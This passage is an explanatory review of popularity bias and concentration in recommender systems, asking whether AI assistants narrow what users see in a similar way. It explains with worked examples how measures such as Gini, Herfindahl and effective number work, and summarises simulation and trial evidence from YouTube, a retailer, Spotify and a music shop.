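# Popularity bias in recommender systems as a model for how AI assistants narrow what their users see

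## What are popularity bias and concentration, and why compare an assistant with a recommender?

A recommender system picks and ranks items from a fixed catalogue for each user, such as films on a streaming service, products in an online shop or articles on a news site. These systems often favour items that are already popular, which researchers call popularity bias, and they often show many people the same few items. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, runs on a large language model and answers in its own words, with or without searching the web. People now ask assistants where to eat, what to read and which product to buy, questions that recommenders used to handle. They also ask about medicine, politics and their own lives, topics that recommenders mostly never covered. If an assistant gives millions of people similar answers, it may narrow what they see much as a recommender can. Researchers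 have measured this narrowing in recommenders for nearly twenty years, and some now try the same measures and explanations on assistants.

### How a recommender works

A recommender starts with a catalogue of items and a history for each user, which can include explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks and purchases. It uses the history to compute a score for every item, estimating how much the user would want it, and shows the few items with the highest scores. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) divides recommenders by the information they use to compute the score. Content-based systems look for items whose descriptions resemble what the user liked before, collaborative filtering relies on the behaviour of other users, and hybrids do both.

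Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* explains collaborative recommendation with a huge grid that has a row for each customer and a column for each film. A cell holds a one if the customer has seen the film and is otherwise blank, and the system fills the grid with probabilities. For shopping, Amazon used a simpler method, familiar from the phrase "people who bought this also bought". The system pulls up a list of related items for each of a visitor's recent purchases. Items that appear on several lists become candidates, weighted by how closely they relate to the purchases.

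The recommendations then depend on how "related" is defined. If Amazon had counted how often buyers of one item also bought another, a few bestsellers (the company's own examples are Harry Potter books and trash bags) would have topped every customer's list. Its researchers instead measured how much more likely buyers of the first item were than customers in general to buy the second. Suppose that 30 per cent of all customers and 31 per cent of tent buyers buy trash bags, while 1 per cent of all customers and 12 per cent of tent buyers buy a camping stove. A plain count ranks the trash bags first. The difference in probabilities is one percentage point for the bags and eleven for the stove, so the researchers' measure ranks the stove first. This measure had a flaw that took years to find. People who buy a lot are more likely to have bought any given pair of items, and the researchers had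 to correct for that.

Popular items still have an advantage. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best-supported "frequently bought together" rules usually involve very popular items, because too few people buy a niche item to show what goes with it. Accuracy scores that average over all users also reward a system for pleasing the majority. For a visitor with no history, the standard advice is to recommend the best-selling items.

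Exposure is what the system shows people, and consumption is what they go on to buy, watch or read. The two influence each other in a feedback loop, because people pay more attention to the top of a list and the system then learns from their purchases. But a study that measures one does not necessarily measure the other.

### Three meanings of popularity bias

Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found no single definition of popularity bias. Some authors call a system biased only when it recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Others count any emphasis on popular items. If one novel makes up half of a shop's sales and the system recommends it to half of the customers, the system is biased under the looser definition but not the stricter one. Still others use the term for the lopsided sales data themselves. Klimashevskaia and colleagues define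 popularity bias as a property of what the system shows, separate from its causes.

That still leaves several properties under one name. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, sorted the existing measures by what they capture:

- how popular the recommended items are on average;
- how far recommendations pile up on a few items in the catalogue;
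- how much more popular a user's recommendations are than the items in that user's own history.

Popularity bias and concentration can occur separately, as a small library shows. It holds eight books, which readers borrowed 90, 80, 70, 60, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times last year, an average of about 39. Four readers each get one recommendation. System A gives each of them a different one of the four most popular books. The recommended books average 75 loans, nearly twice the library's average, so the system favours popular books even though it spreads its recommendations evenly among those four. System B recommends the book borrowed only once to all four readers, which makes its recommendations as concentrated as possible without any bias towards popular books.

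The gap between a recommendation's popularity and that of a user's past choices can differ even between two readers of System A. Suppose the reader who got the 90-loan book had earlier borrowed the books with 80 and 70 loans. The recommended book is a fifth more popular than this reader's usual choice, which is a small mismatch. If the reader who got the 60-loan book had earlier borrowed the books with 4 and 2 loans, the recommended book is twenty times as popular as that reader's usual choice.

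*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) treats popularity bias and concentration as similar outcomes and calls both "concentration", because that word suits more kinds of platform. This may do little harm for a shop, where the most recommended items are often the bestsellers. For assistants, it could hide an important difference. An assistant that sent every visitor in Lisbon to the same obscure café would give highly concentrated recommendations but have no popularity bias. It is clearer to use "popularity bias" for a tendency to favour what is already popular, and "concentration" for an uneven spread of recommendations or answers, whether or not the favoured ones were popular before.

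### One user's range and everyone's range

Narrowing can also happen at two levels. Individual diversity is the range of things one user sees or consumes, and aggregate diversity is the range all users together see or consume. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) gives the standard example of a system that shows everybody the same five very different items. Individual diversity is high because each user's list is varied, but aggregate diversity is low because all users together see only five items. If the system instead showed each user five near-identical items, with a different five for every user, individual diversity would be low and aggregate diversity would be high.

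Some authors define aggregate diversity more narrowly. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), for instance, defines it as the number of distinct items recommended to anyone. Coverage is that number as a share of the catalogue. Neither measures how unevenly recommendations are spread across items. A system that shows one film a million times and a thousand others once each covers 1,001 films, though almost everybody sees the same one.

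How much users differ from one another is easy to confuse with aggregate diversity. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) separates the spread of genres within one user's consumption from the differences between users' averages. When every user counts equally, the two parts add up to the total variance of what everyone consumes, so one can grow while the other shrinks and the total stays the same. Suppose one listener plays only jazz and another plays only metal, and both switch to half jazz and half metal. Each now listens more broadly and the pair's combined mixture is unchanged, but the two listeners no longer differ. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on which quantity is meant, and people who worry about "homogenisation" do not always specify.

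### How an assistant produces an answer

Unlike a recommender, which sorts a catalogue, an assistant is built on a language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are nearly random at first and improve as training adjusts its internal numbers over millions of sentences. The trained model can continue a text but is awkward to talk to. OpenAI (2023) explained that the untuned GPT-4, when asked to write a story about a princess, would usually just continue the sentence.

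Developers therefore tune the model on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual stages. The model first learns to imitate good sample answers. People then compare several of its answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Commercial developers repeat the process with fresh data. The tuned model builds its reply piece by piece, sampling from likely continuations with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

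The model is surrounded by ordinary program code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model and connects the model to outside tools, including optional web search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries, sends them to search providers and may follow up with narrower ones. The answer may then include citations. Location and saved memories can alter the queries. For example, if a user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, the assistant may search for vegan restaurants there without the user asking for them. This is a limited form of personalisation compared with one based on a shop's record of every purchase.

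### What the comparison claims

One reason to compare assistants with recommenders is that both suggest items or provide solutions in response to people's preferences or requests. Pappalardo and colleagues put them in a single class on this ground. They collected 144 articles on the effects of such systems, but none of those on generative AI measured concentration. Other researchers test assistants directly as recommenders. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) examines whether ChatGPT favours popular items, including for users with only a few past interactions.

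How closely an assistant resembles a recommender depends on the task it is given. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) asked language models to name ten restaurants near a given neighbourhood. In one version, the model had to choose from a list of 100 real venues. This is a recommender's task, so a recommender's measures apply directly. In the other version, the model received the place and a profile of the user but no list, so there was no catalogue against which to measure the share it recommended. Ordinary users encounter both situations, since ChatGPT can look up available tables through booking services such as OpenTable or name a restaurant without looking anything up.

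Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, distinguishes conventional rankers from generative models by how they allot exposure. A ranker scores articles that already exist, while a generative model writes out a title, which may be one that occurred often in its training text. Both could leave readers with the same few stories.

The comparison makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that researchers can count an assistant's answers as they count recommendations and get a meaningful number. Concentration is the easiest to measure because it takes only a tally of what the assistant named and a rule for deciding when two answers name the same thing. Average popularity also requires an outside record of how popular each thing already was. Restaurants have reviews and visits, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would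 be for an argument. Comparing an answer with the user's own history requires a record of that history, and an assistant may have only a few saved memories or none.

An assistant's answers may be as lopsided as a recommender's, but for different reasons. A recommender learns from what users did, including what they did because of earlier recommendations. An assistant might favor certain answers because some names recur in its training text, because the people who rated its answers liked familiar ones, or because a search provider ranks the same pages first for everybody. Counting outputs cannot distinguish these causes, yet the right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a common remedy for recommenders is to re-rank the finished list, which does not help much when an assistant generates its answer without a list to re-rank.

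The claim that the harm carries over to assistants is the hardest to assess, because the harm is unsettled even for recommenders. Schirmer and colleagues list harms to creators, who lose audience and income, to users, whose recommendations miss their tastes, to platforms, and to minority cultures. Klimashevskaia and colleagues are less convinced. They point out that newspapers print bestseller lists and that popular items are a sensible offer to a new customer. Most of the papers they reviewed assume that a focus on popular items is bad without asking at what point it does damage in a particular use. Their general argument is stronger, since the harm depends on what is concentrated. Musicians compete for a limited number of plays, so a system that keeps playing the same ten songs takes income from other musicians. Nobody loses anything when all users who ask for the boiling point of water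 get the same correct figure. Much of what people ask an assistant falls between these two cases, and the harm then depends on whether the question has more than one good answer and whether people act on the one they are shown.

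## How is the concentration of recommendations measured?

Anyone who can see a system's recommendations can measure how concentrated they are, though it is hard to settle whether that concentration does any harm. The simplest measure is a table that ranks items by how often the system recommends them. Outsiders usually start there because they can build the table without access to the system's code.

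### Ranking the most recommended items

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on recommendations at YouTube, started tracking them from outside the company in 2016. His website, AlgoTransparency, listed the videos that YouTube recommended most often after a given search. YouTube published how many views and likes a video had, but not how often it had recommended the video. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported Chaslot's example of why that number matters. If a video has 2.5 million views, YouTube may have recommended it 50 million times, or only 500,000 times, with people then sharing it with each other.

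AlgoTransparency told readers how to repeat its method by hand, by searching for a politician's name and then clicking on the first recommended video six times in a row. Its program did this many times from an account with no viewing history and averaged the results. Gutelle noted in *Ex-YouTube Engineer Builds Site* that the top video for "vaccines facts" seemed to feed anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, while "global warming" led to Caillou, a children's cartoon.

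Using an account without a history makes the test repeatable, but most people have a history, and YouTube personalises part of what it recommends. Chaslot also picked the search terms himself. His tables therefore show what YouTube recommended after those searches, but not how often it sent people to conspiracy videos overall. YouTube replied that its system had "changed substantially" since he worked there. That is a weak answer, because Chaslot was counting what the site recommended from 2016 onwards, and he didn't need to know how the code worked to do that.

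A ranking can also make a system look more concentrated than it is, because it leaves out the total. Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018), in *Many Turn to YouTube for Children’s Content, News, How-To Lessons*, ran a much larger count for the Pew Research Center. Their program started from a video on one of 14,509 popular English-language channels, picked one of its top five recommendations at random, and repeated this until it had followed four recommendations. After 174,117 such walks it had collected 696,468 recommendations of 346,086 different videos. A compilation of nursery rhymes came first with 615 recommendations, and 134 videos had more than 100 each. But 615 is less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and more than 70 per cent of the videos came up only once. These figures don't show that YouTube spreads its recommendations widely either, because walks that start from thousands of channels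 will turn up many different videos almost regardless of how the recommender works, and more than walks that all start from one search.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as an item. Matamoros‐Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, collected YouTube's top recommendations for new videos about the coronavirus on 47 days in 2020, again without any personal history. Among the first recommendations in each chain, only 5.7 per cent of the videos came up on two or more days, but 49.4 per cent of the channels did. NBC News came up repeatedly on 32 of the 47 days. An analyst who counted only videos would have missed how often the same few broadcasters were recommended.

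### Top-k share and coverage

Researchers compare systems by turning the counts into a single number. Suppose a streaming service has ten films and recommends one film to each of 100 viewers. The films receive 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0 recommendations. Let $p_i$ be film $i$'s share of all recommendations, so the most recommended film has $p_1 = 0.4$.

The top-k share adds up the shares of the $k$ most recommended items:

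$$T_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here the top film has 40 per cent of the recommendations, the top two have 60 per cent and the top three have 70 per cent. The top-$k$ share is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how recommendations are spread below the cut-off. If the other seven films split their 30 recommendations as 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the top-3 share would still be 70 per cent. It is therefore safer to report the share for several values of $k$.

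A related measure is the share of recommendations that go to films that were already popular. It measures popularity bias, whereas the top-k share measures concentration. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, applied it to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Fewer than 3 per cent of the films had about a fifth of the ratings. One common form of collaborative filtering took all of its recommendations from those films, and two other algorithms took more than 64 per cent and more than 74 per cent of theirs. Results depend heavily on which items count as popular. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that some papers count the top 20 per cent and others only the top 1 per cent, and that their results diverge.

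For a catalogue of $n$ items, coverage is

$$C = \frac{|\{i : p_i > 0\}|}{n}$$

Eight of the ten films receive a recommendation, so coverage is 0.8. Coverage ignores how often each item appears, and it depends on how many recommendations the analyst collects. In *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity*, Antikacioglu and Ravi (2018) point out that when users far outnumber items, even very obscure items may get recommended at least once. A small sample limits coverage, since 100 recommendations can cover at most 100 items in a catalogue of 10,000. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of recommendations.

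### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality, and it works for recommendations if each one counts as a unit of an item's income. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of the films' shares of recommendations, from the least recommended film to the most. In the example, the bottom five films have 15 per cent of the recommendations, the bottom eight have 40 per cent and the bottom nine have 60 per cent. If every film had ten recommendations, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal.

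*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the equivalent formula, where $x_j$ is the number of recommendations for the $j$-th least recommended item:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j - n - 1)\,x_j}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j}$$

With ten films, the weights $2j - n - 1$ run from −9 for the least recommended film to 9 for the most recommended. The weighted sum is 540, and dividing by $10 \times 100$ gives 0.54. If one film received all 100 recommendations, this formula would give only 0.9. Many authors therefore replace the $n$ in the denominator with $n - 1$, which makes the maximum 1 and raises the example's score to 0.60. The correction is negligible for a catalogue of thousands of films.

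Antikacioglu and Ravi observe that recommendations are typically distributed even more unequally than wealth within a country, so Gini values around 0.9 are not unusual. A Gini value does not show which items are recommended most, or how recommendations are spread across the items. For example, the Gini is 0.50 if five of ten films have 20 recommendations each and the other five have none. It is also 0.50 if one film has 60 per cent of the recommendations and the other nine share the rest equally.

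Some papers report one minus Gini and still call it Gini, so a higher number means a more even spread. The example would then score 0.46, or 0.40 with the correction. Dong, Yuan and Shi (2019), in *Alleviating the recommendation bias via rank aggregation*, list a "Gini coefficient" of 0.012 for a standard algorithm on MovieLens and 0.107 for their improved version. As ordinary Gini values, these would mean that both systems spread their recommendations almost evenly and that the new one was slightly worse. The ordinary values are 0.988 and 0.893. The reversed scale also makes the improvement look much larger. The paper reports a gain of 792 per cent, while the ordinary Gini falls by about a tenth.

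Coverage can help show whether a reported Gini is the ordinary version, where 0 means a perfectly even spread, or one minus it. The ordinary Gini can't be lower than one minus coverage, because items with no recommendations already create that much inequality. Abdollahpouri and colleagues print a formula that gives 1 for a perfectly even spread, though their text says that 0 means even. Their basic recommender covers 19.4 per cent of the catalogue, so its ordinary Gini must be at least 0.806. They report 0.885, which must be the ordinary version, because otherwise the ordinary Gini would be only 0.115.

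### Herfindahl index, entropy and effective number

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squared shares:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2$$

In the example, the index is 0.23. If someone draws one of the 100 recommendations at random, puts it back and draws again, there is a 23 per cent chance of getting the same film twice. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. The leading film contributes 0.16 of the 0.23, while the four films with five recommendations each together contribute 0.01. The index is therefore good at detecting a dominant item but poor at detecting changes among obscure ones.

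Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, gives rare items more weight:

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Items with no recommendations add nothing to the sum. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next recommendation, and it is highest when every item is recommended equally often. The example has an entropy of 1.75. The effective number, $e^S$, converts this into a number of items, which is easier to interpret. Here it is about 5.7, so the recommendations are as diverse as if the service recommended 5.7 films equally often. Some papers use logarithms to base 2 for entropy, and the effective number is then $2^S$, which gives the same result.

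The table shows how the measures respond when the recommendations or the catalogue change. It uses the version of Gini with $n$ in the denominator.

| Recommendations | Top item's share | Coverage | Gini | Herfindahl | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| 38, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 38% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 6.3 |
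| The original ten films plus 90 that are never recommended | 40% | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| Five films with 20 each, five with none | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| One film with 60%, nine sharing the rest equally | 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 4.7 |

Moving two recommendations from the leading film to the two neglected ones raises coverage to its maximum, although viewers would hardly notice the difference. Adding 90 never-recommended films to the catalogue raises the Gini coefficient from 0.54 to 0.95, even though the recommendations stay the same. The Herfindahl index and the effective number don't change, because items with no recommendations don't count towards them. This makes them easier to use where there is no catalogue, but it also means they are the same whether a service neglects two films or 92.

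All these measures concern only exposure. A service could achieve a Gini close to 0 by recommending films at random, even though the recommendations would be poor. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) separates coverage, entropy and Gini from measures that also consider whether the items suit the user. Plain counts also give the tenth place on a list the same weight as the first, although people pay more attention to the top. Analysts can correct for this by giving higher places more weight before they calculate the Gini.

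### Adding popularity

Average recommendation popularity takes the average past popularity of the items on each user's list and then averages over users:

$$ARP = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \frac{1}{|L_u|} \sum_{i \in L_u} \phi(i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of users, $L_u$ is the list for user $u$ and $\phi(i)$ is the popularity of item $i$, usually its number of past ratings, purchases or views. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that researchers use this measure and the Gini coefficient most often. Some papers use raw counts for popularity and others rescale them, so the values often can't be compared between papers.

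Suppose that the ten films in the example had past audiences of, in order, 200, 150, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 50, 50 and 50 thousand. The films averaged 100,000 viewers, but the average weighted by recommendations, called average recommendation popularity, is 147,500. The leading film had 20 per cent of the past audience and gets 40 per cent of the recommendations, so the service is biased even under the strict definition. If the service reversed the order, giving 40 recommendations to one of the least popular films and none to the two most popular, average recommendation popularity would fall to 65,000, but the coverage, Gini, Herfindahl index and effective number would not change.

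Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that a system can have a low average popularity without exploring its catalogue, by recommending a few very unpopular items to everyone. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, 2020) gives a similar example with six obscure items and four popular ones. Three users each receive one popular item and the same obscure item. Half of every list is obscure, but the other five obscure items are never recommended.

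A few huge hits can also raise the average a lot. In the Pew study, the starting videos averaged just over 8 million views, the first recommendations nearly 30 million and the last ones more than 40 million, but the 50 most recommended videos averaged 456 million. The average also depends on when the analyst looks up the view counts. One children's video had about 34,000 views when YouTube first recommended it during the study and nearly 30 million by the last time. An analyst who checked only at the end would have concluded that YouTube was recommending an established hit.

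Popularity lift compares the recommendations with what the same people chose before. For a group of users $g$, the usual formula is

$$PL(g) = \frac{A_{rec}(g) - A_{past}(g)}{A_{past}(g)}$$

where $A_{rec}(g)$ is the average popularity of the group's recommendations and $A_{past}(g)$ is the average popularity of the items in its members' histories, with each member counting equally. A lift of zero means that the recommendations are as popular, on average, as the group's earlier choices. A lift of 0.5 means that they are 50 per cent more popular.

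### The same items for different people

Coverage, Gini, the Herfindahl index, entropy and average recommendation popularity are item-centred, meaning they depend on how many recommendations each item receives and not on which users get them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary algorithms that recommend the same 11 items equally often to three users, and so have identical item-centred scores. One gives many obscure items to the user who likes hits and many hits to the user who likes obscure items, while the other matches each user's taste much better.

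The ten-film service shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of its 100 viewers are fans of hits, whose past films had an average audience of 160,000, and half are fans of niche films, whose past films had an average of 80,000. The service gives the 50 most popular of its 100 recommendations to the fans of hits and the other 50 to the niche fans. The recommended films then have an average audience of 190,000 for the fans of hits and 105,000 for the niche fans, so the popularity lifts are 19 and 31 per cent. If the service swaps the two sets of recommendations, the fans of hits get films that are 34 per cent less popular than their usual choices, and the niche fans get films that are 138 per cent more popular. Every film is still recommended the same number of times, and the lift for all 100 viewers together is still 23 per cent. The analyst can therefore detect the swap from the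 lift only by calculating it for each group separately.

Comparing users' lists with each other does not necessarily solve the problem. Dong and colleagues use the Hamming distance, the share of one user's list that does not appear on another's, and average it over all pairs of users. This average depends only on the item counts, because a film that appears on $c$ lists creates $c(c-1)/2$ matching pairs, whichever users those lists belong to. In the example, 1,100 of the 4,950 pairs match, or 22 per cent, so the average distance is 0.78 however the service shuffles its recommendations among users. The 22 per cent is almost the same as the Herfindahl index of 0.23 because both measure the chance that two recommendations match.

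Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose "user popularity deviation" to capture the mismatch. They sort items into popular, middling and obscure, and compare the mix in each user's history with the mix in that user's recommendations. If 30 per cent of the items someone liked were popular, 20 per cent middling and 50 per cent obscure, a list with the same proportions has a deviation of zero. They tested several methods of reducing popularity bias on MovieLens. One that spreads recommendations across the catalogue had a coverage of 0.519 and a Gini of 0.623. Their own method, which matches each user's past mix, had a coverage of 0.281 and a Gini of 0.831, with similar accuracy. The first method was clearly better on these item-centred measures, but its user popularity deviation was 0.302, about twice the matching method's 0.152.

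The matching method unsurprisingly did best on deviation, since it optimises for it. The other method improved coverage and Gini by recommending a large number of films only a few times each, without giving users a mix much closer to their own. User popularity deviation doesn't capture differences in taste, because a documentary and a film noir can be equally obscure and appeal to different people. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also describe two user studies in which computed popularity measures often failed to match what people perceived, so a system can improve on any of these measures without its users noticing.

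## Do recommenders narrow what people consume?

Showing everyone the same ten films narrows what they watch only if they follow the recommendations, so researchers compare what people buy, play or watch with and without them. The usual argument that recommenders narrow consumption is that the feedback loop widens the lead of products that were slightly ahead. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) reduces this loop to two products and two urns of coloured balls, so that its long-run outcome can be calculated.

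### The two-urn model

In a two-urn model, a shop sells only a white product, $w$, and a black one, $b$, to a long line of customers with similar tastes. The first urn represents those tastes, and a share $p$ of its balls are white. Each customer draws a ball and puts it back, and its colour determines which product they would choose without a recommendation. The second urn is the shop's sales record, and it starts with one ball of each colour. The shop recommends whichever product has more balls in the second urn, or tosses a coin if they are tied. The customer accepts the recommendation with probability $r$ and otherwise buys their original choice. A ball for the product bought goes into the second urn before the next customer arrives.

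The chance that a customer buys $w$ depends on which product is ahead:

$$P(\text{buys } w) = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if } w \text{ leads} \\ p(1-r) + r/2 & \text{if they are level} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if } b \text{ leads} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of customers would choose $w$ without a recommendation ($p = 0.6$) and that customers accept 30 per cent of recommendations ($r = 0.3$). The chance that a customer buys $w$ is 0.72 while $w$ leads in sales, 0.57 when the two products are tied and 0.42 while $b$ leads. Once one product leads permanently, $w$'s share of sales settles near 0.72 or 0.42. In the second case, $b$ outsells $w$ by 58 to 42, although most customers prefer $w$. Fleder and Hosanagar use $r = 0.25$ in their example, and the share settles at 0.70 or 0.45.

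Early luck decides which product wins. If $w$ gets one sale ahead, the chance that $b$ ever catches up is 0.28/0.72, or 39 per cent. If $b$ gets one sale ahead, the chance that $w$ ever catches up is 0.42/0.58, or 72 per cent. Each tie restarts the process, but eventually one product takes a lead it never loses. With these numbers, the paper's formula gives $b$ about a 25 per cent chance of winning.

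The recommender usually concentrates sales, but it can also spread them more evenly. With two products, the Gini coefficient (in the version with $n$ in the denominator) is the distance between the leader's share and one half. It is 0.10 without recommendations, 0.22 if $w$ wins and 0.08 if $b$ wins. With recommendations, the average weighted by the chance of each outcome is about 0.18. Sales are more even if $b$ wins, but customers are worse off, because 18 per cent of them buy $b$ although they would have chosen $w$. If $w$ wins, only 12 per cent switch away from their own choice.

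The less-liked product can win only if the recommender has a strong influence relative to customers' preferences. When customers accept 30 per cent of recommendations, $w$ is certain to win if more than about 71 per cent of customers prefer it. If 55 per cent prefer $w$ and customers accept 75 per cent of recommendations, $w$ ends up with either 89 or 14 per cent of sales, and $b$ has a nearly even chance of winning.

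### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions, but the two-urn model can't show this because all its customers have the same tastes. Suppose four readers each buy two books a year, both by a favourite author, and each reader has a different favourite. A recommender then leads three of them to replace one of their two books with one by the fourth reader's favourite. Those three now each read two authors instead of one, so individual diversity rises. But the recommended author now has five of the eight sales and the others have one each, so the effective number of authors falls from 4 to 2.9.

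Fleder and Hosanagar looked for this pattern in a simulation with 50 consumers and 50 products, all placed on a map. Consumers preferred products close to them but knew about only some of the products at first. A recommendation made a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. One system was a standard collaborative filter, which recommended whatever was most popular among similar consumers. The other divided that popularity by the product's total sales, to avoid recommending obvious products. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

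| | Gini of sales | Products each person knew | Different products each person bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Standard filter | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Filter that discounts popularity | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |

With the discounting filter, each person bought a wider range of products while total sales became slightly more concentrated. Later researchers call this combination the "diversity paradox". With the standard filter, each person bought a narrower range and total sales became much more concentrated. But the standard filter also made people aware of more products, which may explain why users feel that recommenders introduce them to a wider range of things.

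The discounting filter usually raised concentration slightly, but sales became more even in 17 per cent of its runs. Sales also became slightly more even on average when recommendations only informed people about a product, without making them more likely to choose it over others they knew. Fleder and Hosanagar doubt that this case is common, because it is hard to show people a product without influencing them.

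More concentrated sales did not necessarily mean harm in the simulation either. When recommendations only made people aware of products, the standard filter concentrated sales a little, but people bought products closer to their tastes. When recommendations strongly influenced their choices, they bought products further from their tastes, because a recommended item could displace a better match.

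### A trial with a million shoppers

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the prediction with data from a randomised trial on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The trial covered 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item. Another tenth saw a panel of products also bought by people who had bought the item. The rest, the control group, saw no panel.

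Both panels concentrated total purchases, the purchase-based one more strongly. Lee and Hosanagar mainly counted purchases by narrow product category, such as speakers or desktop computers. In the control group, the top category had 2.2 per cent of purchases and the top five had 10.0 per cent, compared with 5.6 and 14.5 per cent with the purchase-based panel. The effect varied by department, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products but staying at 0.74 for clothing. Because the groups differed greatly in size and a smaller sample tends to look more concentrated, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the control group to make the comparison fair.

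The trial found no consistent change in the range of items each person bought. This is weak evidence that individual diversity stayed the same, because only 16,774 users bought anything and most of them bought one item. Among film buyers, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell. With the purchase-based panel, more people bought across genres, but comedy's share of sales was 11 percentage points larger than that of the control group's top genre. Only 993 of the trial's million users bought films, so these film results come from a small sample.

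Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products lost market share but sold more in absolute terms. That would help small producers, but it is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Categories outside the top quarter made up 18.5 per cent of purchases in the control group and 16.0 per cent with the purchase-based panel. Buyers made only about 5 per cent more purchases with the panel, so sales in those categories would have fallen by about 9 per cent per buyer. The two analyses may cover different categories, but the claim about niche sales needs a clearer test.

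The trial may also understate the long-term effect of a feedback loop. The system learned from behaviour on the whole website and updated every three days, but most visitors saw no recommendations, so the loop had little chance to build up in two weeks. The trial mostly shows the immediate effect of recommending products already popular with similar shoppers.

### Podcasts and songs

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial at Spotify that seems to contradict the retailer's. The trial compared podcast recommendations personalised from users' music listening with recommendations of podcasts popular among people of similar demographics. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90 per cent. It reduced the average diversity of each user's streams by 11.51 per cent but increased aggregate diversity by 5.96 per cent. Each listener's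 range narrowed on average while listeners became less alike, which is the reverse of the diversity paradox.

The baselines differed, which probably explains much of the contradiction. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw popular podcasts. Personalised lists are likely to vary more between users than lists of popular podcasts, so they can easily spread total listening more widely. The Spotify trial doesn't show whether personalised recommendations would have increased or reduced diversity compared with showing no recommendations.

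Fleder and Hosanagar had found the same dependence on the baseline in their simulation. A list of the five bestsellers produced a Gini of 0.85, higher than either of their personalised filters did. A shop that replaced its bestseller list with the standard filter would therefore spread its sales more evenly, while a shop that added the filter where it had no recommendations before would concentrate its sales. Recommending only the top bestseller gave a Gini of 0.81, no higher than the standard filter's, because one product can't suit everybody and many people ignored it. The standard filter recommended local bestsellers, which people were more willing to accept.

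Evidence from Netflix supports the same conclusion, although it comes from a model of viewers' choices rather than a trial. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that showing everyone the most popular titles would cut viewing by 12 per cent and make it less diverse.

In the Spotify trial, listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered. Recommendations may therefore influence what people later choose for themselves, and counting only clicks on recommended podcasts would miss part of the effect.

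*The Differences Between Recommender Technologies in Their Impact on Sales Diversity* (2013) compared several algorithms in an experiment without a feedback loop. Matt, Hess and Weiß built an online music shop with 277 tracks and asked 507 people to rate 12 other tracks, then choose five from the shop. Every tenth participant was to receive the chosen tracks for free. Participants saw either no recommendations or five tracks from one of four sources.

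| Source of recommendations | Different tracks recommended | Gini of recommendations | Share of recommendations chosen | Gini of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.646 |
| Collaborative filter | 90 | 0.791 | 12.8% | 0.619 |
| Content-based filter | 39 | 0.930 | 10.0% | 0.616 |
| Bestseller list | 5 | 0.982 | 15.9% | 0.645 |
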